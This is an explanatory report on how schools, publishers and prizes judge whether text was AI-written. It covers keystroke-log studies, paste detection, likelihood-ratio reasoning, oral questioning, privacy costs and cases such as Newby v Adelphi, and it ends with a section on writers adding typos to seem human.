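In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs of people editing abstracts of computer science papers. They divided the edits into 3,941 bursts, of which 30% mainly replaced wording, 28% added text, 23% removed it and 19% reorganised it. The typical burst lasted 16 seconds and followed a pause of 34 seconds, far longer than the two-second threshold for a pause.

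People wrote some of those abstracts and a model wrote others. The abstract's source explained only about 0.4% of the variation in how much a burst improved or damaged the text, while the quality of the text before the edit explained 8.5%. How much someone's edits improve or damage a draft is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. Editors' beliefs about the source may matter more. When editors with at least a master's degree learned that an abstract was AI-written, the share of their bursts that reorganised it fell by 16 percentage points.

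### How transcription differs

Someone copying a finished text doesn't need to come up with ideas and has little reason to revise, so transcription is much more linear than composition. In 2024, Crossley and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this difference. Before ChatGPT's release, they had 4,992 online workers write argumentative essays within 30 minutes. They then had other workers copy 500 of the better essays word for word.

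| Average per essay | Composed | Transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Pauses of two seconds or more | 79 | 67 |
| Length of pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Pauses within words (0.2 seconds or more) | 409 | 765 |
| Typical time between revisions | 6.3 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
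| Final text as a share of text produced | 82% | 95% |

Copyists made almost as many long pauses as writers did, so counting pauses is not much help in telling them apart. The location of the pauses is more informative. Writers stopped before sentences, presumably to plan them, while copyists stopped more often in the middle of words, probably to look back at the source.

A classifier trained on 65 such measures correctly classified 99% of the 300 test essays. The three it got wrong included one composed essay according to the paper's table, but two according to its discussion. The discussion says the writers of those two essays paused for a long time and then typed nearly final sentences, and one of them deleted nothing. Crossley and colleagues suggest that these writers planned carefully, but can't rule out that they used an early AI model.

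The 99% figure is a good measure of how much composing differs from copying, but a poor forecast of how well a school could catch copyists. The copyists in the study were told to reproduce the text exactly and had no reason to hide that they were copying. The composers and copyists were also different people, so some of the contrast may come from individual differences.

A student who rewords a model's essay while typing it is harder to detect than one who copies it. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, had students answer questions unaided and then with a chat model's help. Some copied the model's answers and others paraphrased them. Keystroke detectors recognised the copied answers well but the paraphrased ones clearly less well. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) found the same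 pattern in Korean, for human judges as well as for software. Rewording takes some of the same mental work as composing, which may make their keystroke logs more alike.

### Davalos and Zhang's experiment

Most people who use a model's text paste it in because that's quicker than retyping it. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) tested whether timing alone can distinguish someone who pastes in nearly a whole document from someone who writes with a model's help. They used a public collection of 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays while GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, offered short suggestions. The writer accepted fewer than three suggestions in 194 sessions and three or more in the other 1,253.

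Davalos and Zhang most wanted to study a behaviour they call delegation, but no public collection contained it, so they simulated 400 sessions of it. Each simulated writer pasted one to three blocks that made up 90 to 98% of the document, paused as if to read the text, and then edited 3 to 12% of the characters at a real writer's pace.

| Median per session | Little AI | Collaboration | Simulated pasting |
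|---|---|---|---|
| Largest burst (characters) | 242 | 167 | 1,477 |
| Pauses of two seconds or more per 100 events | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Time between keystrokes (milliseconds) | 112 | 144 | 145 |

The simplest test flags a session if its largest burst exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of 511 characters, roughly 85 words, caught 97% of the simulated pastings and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. A burst above the cut-off was about 57 times as likely in a pasted session as in a real one (97 ÷ 1.7). If 50 of 1,000 essays were pasted (an invented base rate), the test would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 950, so about a quarter of the flagged essays would not have been pasted.

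Steady typing can cause false flags. At the typical speed in the sessions with little AI, somebody who types for 58 seconds without a two-second pause produces more than 511 characters. A tool that records pastes separately would not confuse this with text inserted all at once. In keystroke logs from 487 programming students in 2019, Davalos and Zhang found a single insertion of more than 100 characters in only 0.2% of the logs.

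A classifier trained on eight measures of bursts, pauses, typing speed and deletions worked better than the cut-off, mistaking only 1 of the 1,447 real sessions for pasting. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for pasting but only 0.610 for sessions with little AI use, which it often confused with collaboration.

A model's suggestions resemble ordinary bursts in length. In the collaborative sessions, they averaged 68 characters, compared with 36 for the writer's own bursts, but they were longer than 95% of the writer's bursts in only 19% of sessions. About 93% of the suggested characters remained in the final text. A writer can therefore accept and keep a great deal of a model's prose, one sentence at a time, without leaving an unusual record. Davalos and Zhang consider it desirable that permitted use goes unflagged, but this also means a school that forbids all AI help can't enforce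 its rule with timing data.

Their comparison with programming gave a similar result for pasting. In 219 real coding records, the median largest insertion was 167 characters without AI and 354 with it, compared with 685 in 150 simulated pastings, and the classifier again rarely mistook real work for pasting. But programmers kept only 14% of the accepted suggestions intact, a smaller share than writers did, perhaps because they have to look again at code that fails to run. The size of this difference is uncertain because the measures for prose and code aren't directly comparable.

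The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the behaviour they then detected. They defined pasting as a very large insertion followed by light editing, so it was to be expected that insertion size would identify it. The real sessions also came from paid online workers using a model that offered at most about 30 tokens at a time, not from students with a deadline and a modern chat model. The 1.7% and the 1 in 1,447 are therefore false-positive rates for one kind of writing, in which all the work happened inside the recorded document.

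### Reading a timeline

Davalos and Zhang plot the running total of changed characters against time for each session. In real sessions, the line climbs steadily, with small steps where the writer accepted suggestions. In a pasted session, it jumps almost vertically and then stays nearly flat while the writer polishes the text. The invented record below, of a 485-word essay, shows the pasted pattern.

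| Time | Length in characters | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 19:02 | 0 | Student opens the document |
| 19:04 | 2,790 | One insertion |
| 19:04 to 19:12 | 2,790 | No changes |
| 19:12 to 19:31 | 2,910 | 14 small edits, adding 155 characters and deleting 35 |
| 19:33 | 2,910 | Student submits |

An examiner would start with the steepest rise. Typing 2,790 characters at 112 milliseconds each takes over five minutes, so the student can't have typed them all at 19:04. The 14 edits changed 190 characters, or about 7% of the inserted text, within the range that Davalos and Zhang simulated. The student may have spent the eight minutes without changes reading the text or doing something else.

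The examiner can conclude from the timeline that the student brought in a nearly complete text and edited it lightly, but not who wrote that text. If the student can produce a Word file with two weeks of saved versions, the jump in the timeline was only a move from one program to another, and the Word file is the record worth reading. If the inserted block is mostly the teacher's template, it isn't evidence of who wrote the rest.

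A line that rises evenly to 2,900 characters in 12 minutes, about four characters a second, with hardly any deletions or returns to earlier passages, looks more like transcription. The source could be a chat model's essay or the student's own handwritten draft. Short climbs, flat stretches before new sentences and frequent returns to earlier passages look like composition.

### Whether pauses follow the difficulty of the text

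People who compose should pause longer before the parts that are harder to write, while copyists should pause wherever they happen to look up. Condrey proposes to measure this with a rank correlation. Each word gets a rank for its complexity, such as how unexpected it is, and another for the length of the pause before it. If there are no ties, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

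where *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks, Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences, and *n* is the number of words. Take five words ranked 1 to 5 for complexity. If their pauses rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the pauses rank 4, 1, 3, 5, 2, the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 0. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composition and below 0.15 for transcription.

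These ranges come from different collections, with different people doing different tasks, so they don't show how much the measure changes when one person switches from composing to copying. Condrey's main test used seven timing measures, including an approximation of this correlation, on logs from 4,971 writers. The logs came from a collection of argumentative essays by adults in the United States, described in *The KLiCKe corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025). Condrey tested the classifier on each writer after training it on all the others.

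Condrey's AUC was 0.83 for separating genuine composition from several kinds of copied or faked record. By the same rough bell-curve estimate as for the product reviews, a cut-off with equal error rates for the two groups would misjudge about 25% of each. That error rate is far too high to support an accusation against an individual student. The result is also much worse than Crossley and colleagues' 99%, partly because Condrey included people who were trying to deceive. Condrey doesn't explain how the faked records were made, so it is hard to say how realistic they were.

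Condrey also has a commercial interest in the method because Condrey's company, Writerslogic, develops tools of this kind. *Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) presents a system for producing evidence that text came from a physical keyboard.

A typing record can show that somebody typed a text but not that they composed it. People can also fake such records. Condrey argues that the link between pauses and content is much harder to fake than typing rhythm, but concedes that a determined person could do it.

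### Honest writers with suspicious records

In a revision log, many ordinary ways of working look like cheating because they can add a large block of text at once. Davalos and Zhang list drafting in another program, dictating, returning to work done offline, and pasting in an instructor's template.

A person who types up their own handwritten draft leaves a record of transcription. Mehta and colleagues trained and tested their detectors partly on a collection from 196 people who wrote short texts and later retyped them. The researchers used the retyped texts as examples of assisted writing. A detector trained this way learns to flag copying, even when the typist wrote the original text.

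Writers also revise and type differently. *Zooming in on the process product nexus* (2025) found that second-language writers concentrated more on local revisions, while first-language writers' revisions more often affected the argument or coherence of the whole text. A teacher who expects real writers to move paragraphs around may therefore misread a learner's log. Condrey warns that learners may pause to find a word even when they are copying, and that people who type with two fingers, have a motor impairment or use a screen reader pause for reasons unrelated to planning. Touchscreens also change the timing, and someone who composes by dictation leaves no keystrokes to analyse. Condrey cites one large study of writing assessments in which keystroke-based detectors treated demographic groups almost equally, but none of these tests shows how they treat disabled writers.

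Comparing students with their own earlier records would avoid some of these problems if people wrote in the same way each time. Mostly they don't. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, analysed 8,576 classroom sessions by 423 American pupils in grades 7 and 8. For each measure, they calculated

stability = variation between pupils ÷ (variation between pupils + variation within pupils)

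A value near 1 means pupils differ from each other but each behaves consistently from task to task. A value near 0 means almost all the variation comes from the same pupil writing differently on different occasions. Most measures, including most of those for revision, were at or near 0. The main exceptions were measures of pauses within and around words, which reached 0.68 in one group of pupils but were lower in the others.

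If a pupil made 120 revisions in last month's story and 40 in today's lab report, the drop is weak evidence that something is wrong. Typing speed is more consistent, but it is better evidence of who was typing than of whether they were composing. Ability had a small effect on pausing, with the most proficient pupils pausing about 5% less within words and 8% less at clause breaks than pupils at the basic level.

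### The privacy cost

A revision record can reveal much more than a finished essay. Grammarly Authorship collects text the writer deleted, the names of sites they copied from, and their prompts to AI tools. If a student types an angry sentence about a teacher and then deletes it, the report's replay may still show it. Writers can preview the report and leave out the replay when they share it. Grammarly keeps the data on the writer's device until they open a report, then on its servers for up to 24 hours, or up to 12 months if they share the report.

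Keystroke timing is sensitive even without the words, because typing rhythm can identify people. Mehta and colleagues cite a finding that 100 keystrokes can be enough to pick one person out of 1,000. Condrey proposes recording only the timings, rounded to the nearest five milliseconds or so, which should blur a person's typing rhythm but hardly affect a pause of several seconds. Condrey estimated this benefit from earlier studies rather than measuring it. Condrey also notes that students expect teachers to judge their words, not their pauses, and argues that students should be able to refuse without losing marks.

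Giving students control may not be enough to reassure them. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026), a study of how programming students see authorship tracking, describes earlier research by Syndergaard and Edwards in which students could delete parts of their keystroke history and check their own files for signs of plagiarism. These options hardly changed how comfortable the students said they were.

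Another option is to collect less data. Davalos and Zhang calculate that a log can reveal large pastes even if it records only how much text changed, as rarely as every 45 seconds, and none of the words. One of the four safeguards they propose is telling students in advance what the log records. Such a log can't show where a writer paused or what they deleted, so it lacks most of the evidence that distinguishes composing from transcribing. A school that only wants to know whether an essay was pasted in all at once doesn't need to record every keystroke.

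## Combining the evidence and reaching a finding

An examiner may have conflicting evidence, such as a detector's flag, an ordinary-looking revision record and an essay with no typos. The examiner can use likelihood ratios to weigh these together, provided they have reasonable figures and don't count the same clue twice.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A department receives 1,000 essays, and a chat model wrote 200 of them, a base rate of 1 in 5. The department's detector flags 90% of the model-written essays (180 of 200) and 1% of the human-written ones (8 of 800). A model wrote 180 of the 188 flagged essays, so the chance that a model wrote a given flagged essay is about 96%.

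Now suppose the essays are short, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of human texts at that length. It still flags 180 model essays, but it also flags 80 human ones. The chance that a flagged essay came from a model drops to 180 ÷ 260, or 69%, though the teacher sees the same flag as before.

One flagged student then provides a revision record that looks like normal composition. Suppose 60% of the wrongly flagged students have such a record, compared with 20% of the students who submitted a model's text. The record is then three times as likely if the student wrote the essay. Of the flagged essays, 48 human essays and 36 model essays have such a record, so the chance that a model wrote this one falls to 36 ÷ 84, or 43%.

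The odds formula gives the same answer. The prior odds are 4 to 1 on a person. The flag is nine times more probable if a model wrote the essay, so its ratio in favour of a person is 1/9, and the ratio for the record is 3:

posterior odds = 4 × 1/9 × 3 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 on a person mean a 57% chance of a person and a 43% chance of a model.

The base rate is usually the least certain figure. The table repeats the calculation for three base rates and gives the chance that a model wrote the essay.

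| Share of essays written by a model | Flag, 1% false positives | Flag, 10% false positives | Flag, 10% false positives, and a normal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 96% | 69% | 43% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 75% |

An examiner who doesn't know the base rate can calculate the result with a low guess and again with a high one. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the evidence isn't enough to decide the case. Surveys of AI use are a poor source for these guesses. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates said they used AI to help with assessed work, but that figure includes students who only asked a chatbot to explain a concept.

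A detector's percentage can't replace this calculation. Schnell (2026) lists several things that "98% AI-generated" might mean in *Who Wrote This? Turing, Total Variation, and the Mathematics of AI-Text Detection*, including the share of sentences that look machine-written and a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. Even a true probability would depend on the mix of texts used to calibrate the detector, which may be very different from the mix in a particular classroom.

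A large likelihood ratio doesn't remove the need to consider the prior odds. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes analysts who see a tiny false-positive rate and assume that a flagged person is probably guilty. That assumption can hold for DNA evidence, because a ratio of about a trillion outweighs prior odds of one in a million. The ratio of 9 for a flag on a short essay is far too small to do the same.

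### When the ratios can be multiplied

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the author is known. This means that human essays with one sign must be no more likely than other human essays to have the second sign, and the same must be true of model essays.

Clean grammar and a detector's flag often fail this test. Mistakes make a text less predictable, so a detector that measures predictability can give a higher score to an essay without them. The next example uses the same 1,000 short essays, with some more invented figures.

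| | Model essays (200) | Human essays (800) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 160 | 320 |
| Flagged | 180 | 80 |
| Flagged and no mistakes | 144 | 64 |

A lack of mistakes is twice as common in the model essays as in the human ones (80% against 40%). An examiner who therefore doubled the odds after a flag would raise the chance that a model wrote the essay from 69% to 82%. But a model wrote 144 of the 208 essays that were flagged and had no mistakes (last row), which is still 69%. The clean grammar adds nothing here because the detector's flag already reflects it.

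Results from several detectors overlap in the same way. Schnell notes that in the 2023 Stanford study of learners' essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three essays in common at most, given their average error rate of 61.3% (0.613⁷ × 91). If a teacher had run one of those 18 essays through all seven detectors, the seven flags would have provided little more evidence than one.

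A style mismatch and a detector's flag may also share a cause, since a grammar tool can both remove a student's writing habits from a text and make the prose more predictable. When two signs may share a cause, it is safer to count only the stronger one, unless someone has tested how often they occur together in texts written by people.

More supporting documents do not always make a stronger case. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about AI and false positives in science, argues that evidence adds nothing, no matter how much there is, if it is as easy to produce when a claim is false as when it is true. A student who submitted a model's essay can also ask the model for an outline and two rough drafts, so ten loose files of that kind may be worth little more than one. A version history that a separate company's server recorded over three weeks is harder to fabricate afterwards.

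### Why an absence of mistakes proves little

A clean essay should be compared with other essays by the same kind of writer. In the invented example from the start of the report, 60 in 100 human essays and 95 in 100 model essays had no typos. If a model wrote 1 in 5 of the essays, finding no typos raises the chance that a model wrote this one from 20% to 28%, which is already a small change.

Clean spelling barely changes the estimate for a careful writer. If 90 in 100 of this student's own essays have no typos, the ratio is 90 ÷ 95, and the chance that a model wrote the essay rises only from 20% to 21%. The same is true for anyone who uses a spellchecker, has a parent read the draft or works with a tutor. Before treating clean spelling as suspicious, the examiner can ask how the student checks their work and look at earlier assignments. A sudden lack of misspellings would be more informative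 if the student's essays had always contained a dozen, but a newly installed spellchecker would also cause this.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

A 43% chance that a model wrote the essay neither justifies a finding against the student nor clears them. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a normal outcome, especially for short texts with no record of how they were written. They point out that most guesses of guilt will be wrong where violations are rare.

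They also want the finding to address whether the writer broke the rule that applied. A peer reviewer who writes an assessment and has a model correct the English complies with most conferences' rules, but a detector would be more likely to flag that review than one written entirely by a person. A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot breaks the rules, even if they then write every word of the review themselves.

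Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that a report state the prior assumption, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the remaining uncertainty. In the worked example, the examiner might write: "Assuming that models write one in five of these essays, the chance that a model wrote this one is about 43%. The detector is unreliable at this length, and we haven't yet spoken to the student." This gives an accused student much more to respond to than "AI detected" does, because the student can challenge the one-in-five assumption or supply the missing evidence.

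### Asking the writer

A finished essay can't answer questions, as Schnell notes, so it helps to question the student. The useful questions are about decisions in that text, such as why the student chose one example over another or what they cut from an earlier draft. A general question about the topic mostly tests whether the student has studied it.

In a New York University course described in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026), students submitted well-argued project analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos replaced the final exam with an oral exam conducted by an AI system, for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. In surveys, 70% of respondents in the first group and 66% in the second agreed that it tested their actual understanding. These figures reflect students' opinions,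 and the study didn't establish who had written the projects, so it can't show how often genuine authors fail to explain their own work.

Sarne and colleagues ran a larger trial with 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The course allowed students to use AI for the programming. An AI system read each student's program and asked three questions about specific lines, and the student typed the answers. The system gave one rating for whether the student understood the code and another for whether they seemed to have written it. Only staff saw the second rating, and it never affected a grade.

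Two of its reports show why the ratings need to be separate. One student's code had strong signs of machine generation, with the same pattern in four files and no traces of development, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92, and the system recorded authorship as established. Another student couldn't explain a command in their loop, misdescribed what the loop did, and then asked for a different question, saying they hadn't written that line. The system recorded authorship as not established and passed the case to staff.

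Authorship was recorded as established in 438 of 461 usable sittings, partially established in 4 and not established in 19. Nobody knew independently who had written the code, so the error rate can't be calculated from these figures. The system's marking of answers was also fallible. Only five students appealed against the oral part of their grade, but all five won.

A poor interview is weaker evidence that a student didn't write the code than it seems. In this trial, the scores for understanding had no clear relationship with the quality of the code (a correlation of −0.07) but a moderate one with students' average grades across the degree (0.42). A weak student who wrote every line may therefore do badly. Sarne and colleagues also cite a 2021 study, from before chat models were common, in which about a third of students in introductory courses whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled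 to explain their own code.

Suppose a third of genuine essay writers struggled in the same way. Even if everyone who submitted a model's text struggled, a poor interview would be only three times as likely for them as for genuine writers. Adding a poor interview to the worked example would then raise the chance that a model wrote the text from 43% to at most 69%. The true figure for essays could be quite different, because explaining an argument in ordinary language isn't much like explaining a program. A good interview is also limited evidence, because a student can study a model's essay the night before, and someone who understands the argument may still have let a model write the sentences.

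### Whom oral questioning disadvantages

Questioning people aloud also measures how well they speak under pressure. *Designing AI-resilient assessment in higher education* identifies four groups at a disadvantage when an oral defence counts heavily: students with speech or hearing impairments, those with severe anxiety or autism, people working in a second or third language, and online students whose courses have no live sessions. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that examiners who mark fluency will penalise students who stammer. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) argues more broadly that universities risk rewarding the "gift of the gab" without teaching it.

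The New York University surveys support part of this. In the first group, 83% of respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one, compared with 63% in the second. One international student wrote that they sometimes knew the answer but struggled to express it in English under pressure. The software made things worse in the first group by asking "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence, often while students were still thinking. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations said they found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams.

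An examiner can reduce these disadvantages by putting the questions in writing, accepting typed answers and allowing long pauses. Bar-Ilan's system took typed answers in Hebrew or English and gave extra time to students entitled to it. Hesitation, eye contact and a shaky voice shouldn't count, since an innocent person who is accused has good reason to be nervous.

Some researchers would stop investigating authorship. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can now establish with confidence whether a person produced a piece of work, and that assessments should instead be designed to show what the student can do. Redesigning assessments may be sensible for future courses, but it doesn't help a teacher with an essay that is already in dispute.

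### Taking a supervised sample

The other option is to have the student write something under supervision. This gives the examiner a text of known origin to compare with the disputed one in quality and style. The comparison is fair only if the conditions are similar. A student who wrote the original over a week with a spellchecker and books will write differently in 40 minutes by hand, and the sample may be too short for a reliable comparison of style.

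A sudden drop in quality doesn't prove that a person had help with the earlier work. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) compares midterm and final scores in a class where the midterm had come under suspicion, and concludes that two scores can't show whether a particular student cheated. A student who had no help can do far worse on the final because a bad day coincides with a change of format, and one who had help can get two similar scores by luck. The course voided the midterm for everyone and gave the final more weight, which dealt with the unreliable exam without accusing anyone.

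If the student writes a new sample much like the disputed essay, that is good evidence in their favour, because a person who relied on a model would find it hard to do. A worse sample is more ambiguous, because the student may just have had a bad day. A second sample, written with their usual tools and enough time, would show whether that was the reason.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. The publisher Hachette then took it on, and by early 2026 it was on sale in the UK, with an American edition due that spring. Readers had begun to criticize passages online. One Goodreads reviewer was "quite certain that this was written by ChatGPT", according to Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*. Dunne reports in *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations* that a detection program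 rated the book 78% AI-generated.

In March 2026 The New York Times took its evidence to Hachette. According to The Washington Times (2026), the publisher cancelled the American edition a day later and said it had carried out a thorough review. It also withdrew the British edition. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that Hachette had concluded that AI generated large portions of the book. Ballard denies using AI to write it. For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026) reports that she told The New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used AI.

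A novel gives a detector much more text to analyze than a student essay does, so a high result for a whole book deserves some weight. But the 78% could be a share of the text or a score, and it isn't the chance that the accusation is true. Passages from one book also aren't independent, because if an author's style causes an error in one chapter, it may cause the same error in every chapter.

More importantly, the detector can't distinguish between the accusation and Ballard's explanation. The published text would be full of machine phrasing whether Ballard or the editor ran the manuscript through a chat model, so the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is close to 1. The manuscript she sent to the editor would be much better evidence, especially if a dated copy survives in an old email. The detector's result could support a publisher's decision not to sell the text, but not a finding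 about who used the AI.

Publishers may withdraw from a book deal without a finding about who wrote the text. Rodriguez Louro mentions the crime novelist Jerry Falade, who lost a deal worth more than $2 million after his agents said they could no longer determine how his manuscript had come together. Their doubt doesn't establish that he used AI.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation's annual prize for unpublished fiction drew more than 7,800 entrants in 2026. In May, after the foundation named its five regional winners, readers alleged that AI had written some of the stories, especially "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. *Literary Prizewinners Are Facing AI Allegations. It Feels Like the New Normal* reports that the detector Pangram classified two of the winning stories, including Nazir's, as fully AI-generated and a third as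 partly AI-generated. Sharon Aruparayil, who wrote the third story, told The Independent that it had had "only human hands and eyes on it" (*AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*).

The foundation at first relied on the shortlisted writers' word. Its director-general said in a statement of 19 May, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026), that all of them had confirmed they used no AI, and that the prize had to operate on a "principle of trust" until a reliable test existed. The foundation wouldn't use detectors because submitting unpublished work to them raised concerns about consent and ownership.

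The foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. It interviewed all the regional winners about their creative process, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", and the awards stood.

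Pangram's flags were evidence that deserved an answer, because independent tests have found that it very rarely flags human writing. But those tests mostly used older texts, and Pangram may wrongly flag literary fiction in regional varieties of English more often. The foundation's objection to detectors was weaker for the winning stories than for other entries, because the literary magazine Granta had already published them.

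The foundation collected the right kind of evidence for a dispute about process. Drafts that show a story changing over months, from a writer who can explain the changes, could outweigh a detector's result. But the foundation didn't describe in its statement what the drafts contained or how anyone checked the time stamps, so an outsider can't judge how strong the evidence was. The foundation was also reviewing its own prize. Its conclusion may well be right, but it is firmer than drafts and interviews usually justify, because a writer can take a phrase or a plot from a chat model without leaving a trace in the file.

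The review didn't settle the matter for everyone. Granta ended its collaboration with the prize after the dispute, The Art Hub (2026) reports. The foundation stood by its result but postponed opening the 2027 prize until January while it reviews its entry rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

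Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had rated the essay 100% AI-generated, and Oelze wrote that it lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion (or any college student)", according to Newsday. Oelze also said Newby had admitted using Grammarly in an earlier conversation, but Newby said he had told Oelze that a tutor had helped with grammar.

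Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, and both had classified the essay as human. The university's academic integrity officer still found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and advised Newby to write back that he hadn't used AI. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal. A second offence could have led to expulsion, and the family sued. Newby's mother put the cost at six figures.

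On 28 January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation. She also found that the officer hadn't considered the other detectors' results, that Newby hadn't been allowed an adviser, and that an appeal to the person who made the original decision wasn't meaningful.

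The judge, Marber, didn't decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks only whether the university acted rationally and followed its own rules.

The evidence on both sides was thin. Turnitin's 100% score came with no error rate for essays like this one. The two results in Newby's favour came from detectors that his parents had chosen, and a clean result is generally weaker evidence than a flag. The remark about Newby's voice came in his first semester, when Oelze can't have had much of his writing to compare, and the tutor's help could also have changed the style. The tutor could have described how the essay was written, which would probably have been more useful than a third or fourth detector. An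 oral examination would have been a poor test for Newby, who has language and auditory processing disorders.

A finding based on style evidence survived a court challenge in Minnesota, where the procedure was fairer. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide for universities by the law firm Steptoe, describes Yang v. Neprash, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam. The evidence was that his answers didn't match his earlier writing and contained ideas the course hadn't covered. In October 2025 a federal court dismissed his complaint because he had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and a right of appeal. The court ruled only that Yang had had a proper opportunity to challenge the evidence. This evidence was open to challenge too, because a student can get unfamiliar ideas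 from wider reading and a mismatch in style doesn't identify a model as the author.

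## Deciding whether to leave mistakes in your own writing

Orion Newby had to go to court to clear his record, so even a writer who never uses a chat model has reason to avoid sounding like one. Leaving in a typo, or adding one, takes little effort, but it helps only if the reader would otherwise be suspicious and the typo removes the suspicion. The reader may also think less of the writer for the misspelling.

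### How typos gained a better reputation

Readers haven't always blamed the writer for a typo. The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* (2026) explains that in early modern England, printers set books from handwritten manuscripts, so authors could blame the printers for mistakes. Some did so in printed lists of corrections, complaining that the printer was drunk or absent. Once people typed their own pages, a typo suggested that the writer hadn't bothered to proofread.

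This was still the usual view in 2006, when Nicole Ellison studied online dating. According to Hindi, Ellison told Time that readers took a typo to mean the writer was uneducated or didn't care. Ellison now thinks that "a typo maybe signals that you actually do care", because the writer took the time to write the message. This is an expert's impression, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2006 study to check it.

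According to The Atlantic, some job applicants deliberately add typos to their cover letters, and audiences have praised celebrities and chief executives for messages full of mistakes. Veltman (2025) interviewed Peter Sleiman, the creative director of a video agency, who sometimes leaves out a full stop or misspells a word to seem human. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that AI detectors are also making writers rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, describes young job seekers rewriting their CVs for fear of sounding like AI. These reports don't establish how common such changes are.

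The best argument for adding a typo comes from employers. In a survey of 250 UK business leaders by the consultancy BCG, 69% said they prefer applications with minor mistakes because these reassure them that no AI was involved (*UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications*). But employers may not act this way when they read real applications. In the same survey, 66% said they find it easy to tell when an applicant has used AI, yet recruiters in the Netherlands did no better than chance when researchers tested them on real cover letters, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*.

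### Why a sign has to be costly to fake

Economists use the word "signal" for something people do that lets others judge what they can't observe directly, such as an applicant's ability or a friend's remorse. In signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, a signal is believable if faking it isn't worth the trouble. It separates honest senders from imitators when

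cost to an honest sender < value of being believed < cost to an imitator

Suppose two people would each spend up to 20 minutes making an email believable. One used to share a flat with the reader and can mention the night the boiler burst, which takes a minute. The other is a stranger posing as that flatmate, who might need hours to find out about the boiler and so wouldn't try. A typo takes either of them about a second, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Bad spelling also lowers the reader's opinion of the writer, but this hurts the imitator no more than the honest writer. An honest writer who spells carefully may even mind the typo more than someone who uses a tool like Sinceerly to add it.

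Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, draw on earlier work to name three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and it requires some sacrifice. Their example is a handwritten apology, which takes more time than a text message and is harder to fake. A typo is easy to fake, and the reader can't verify that it was an accident.

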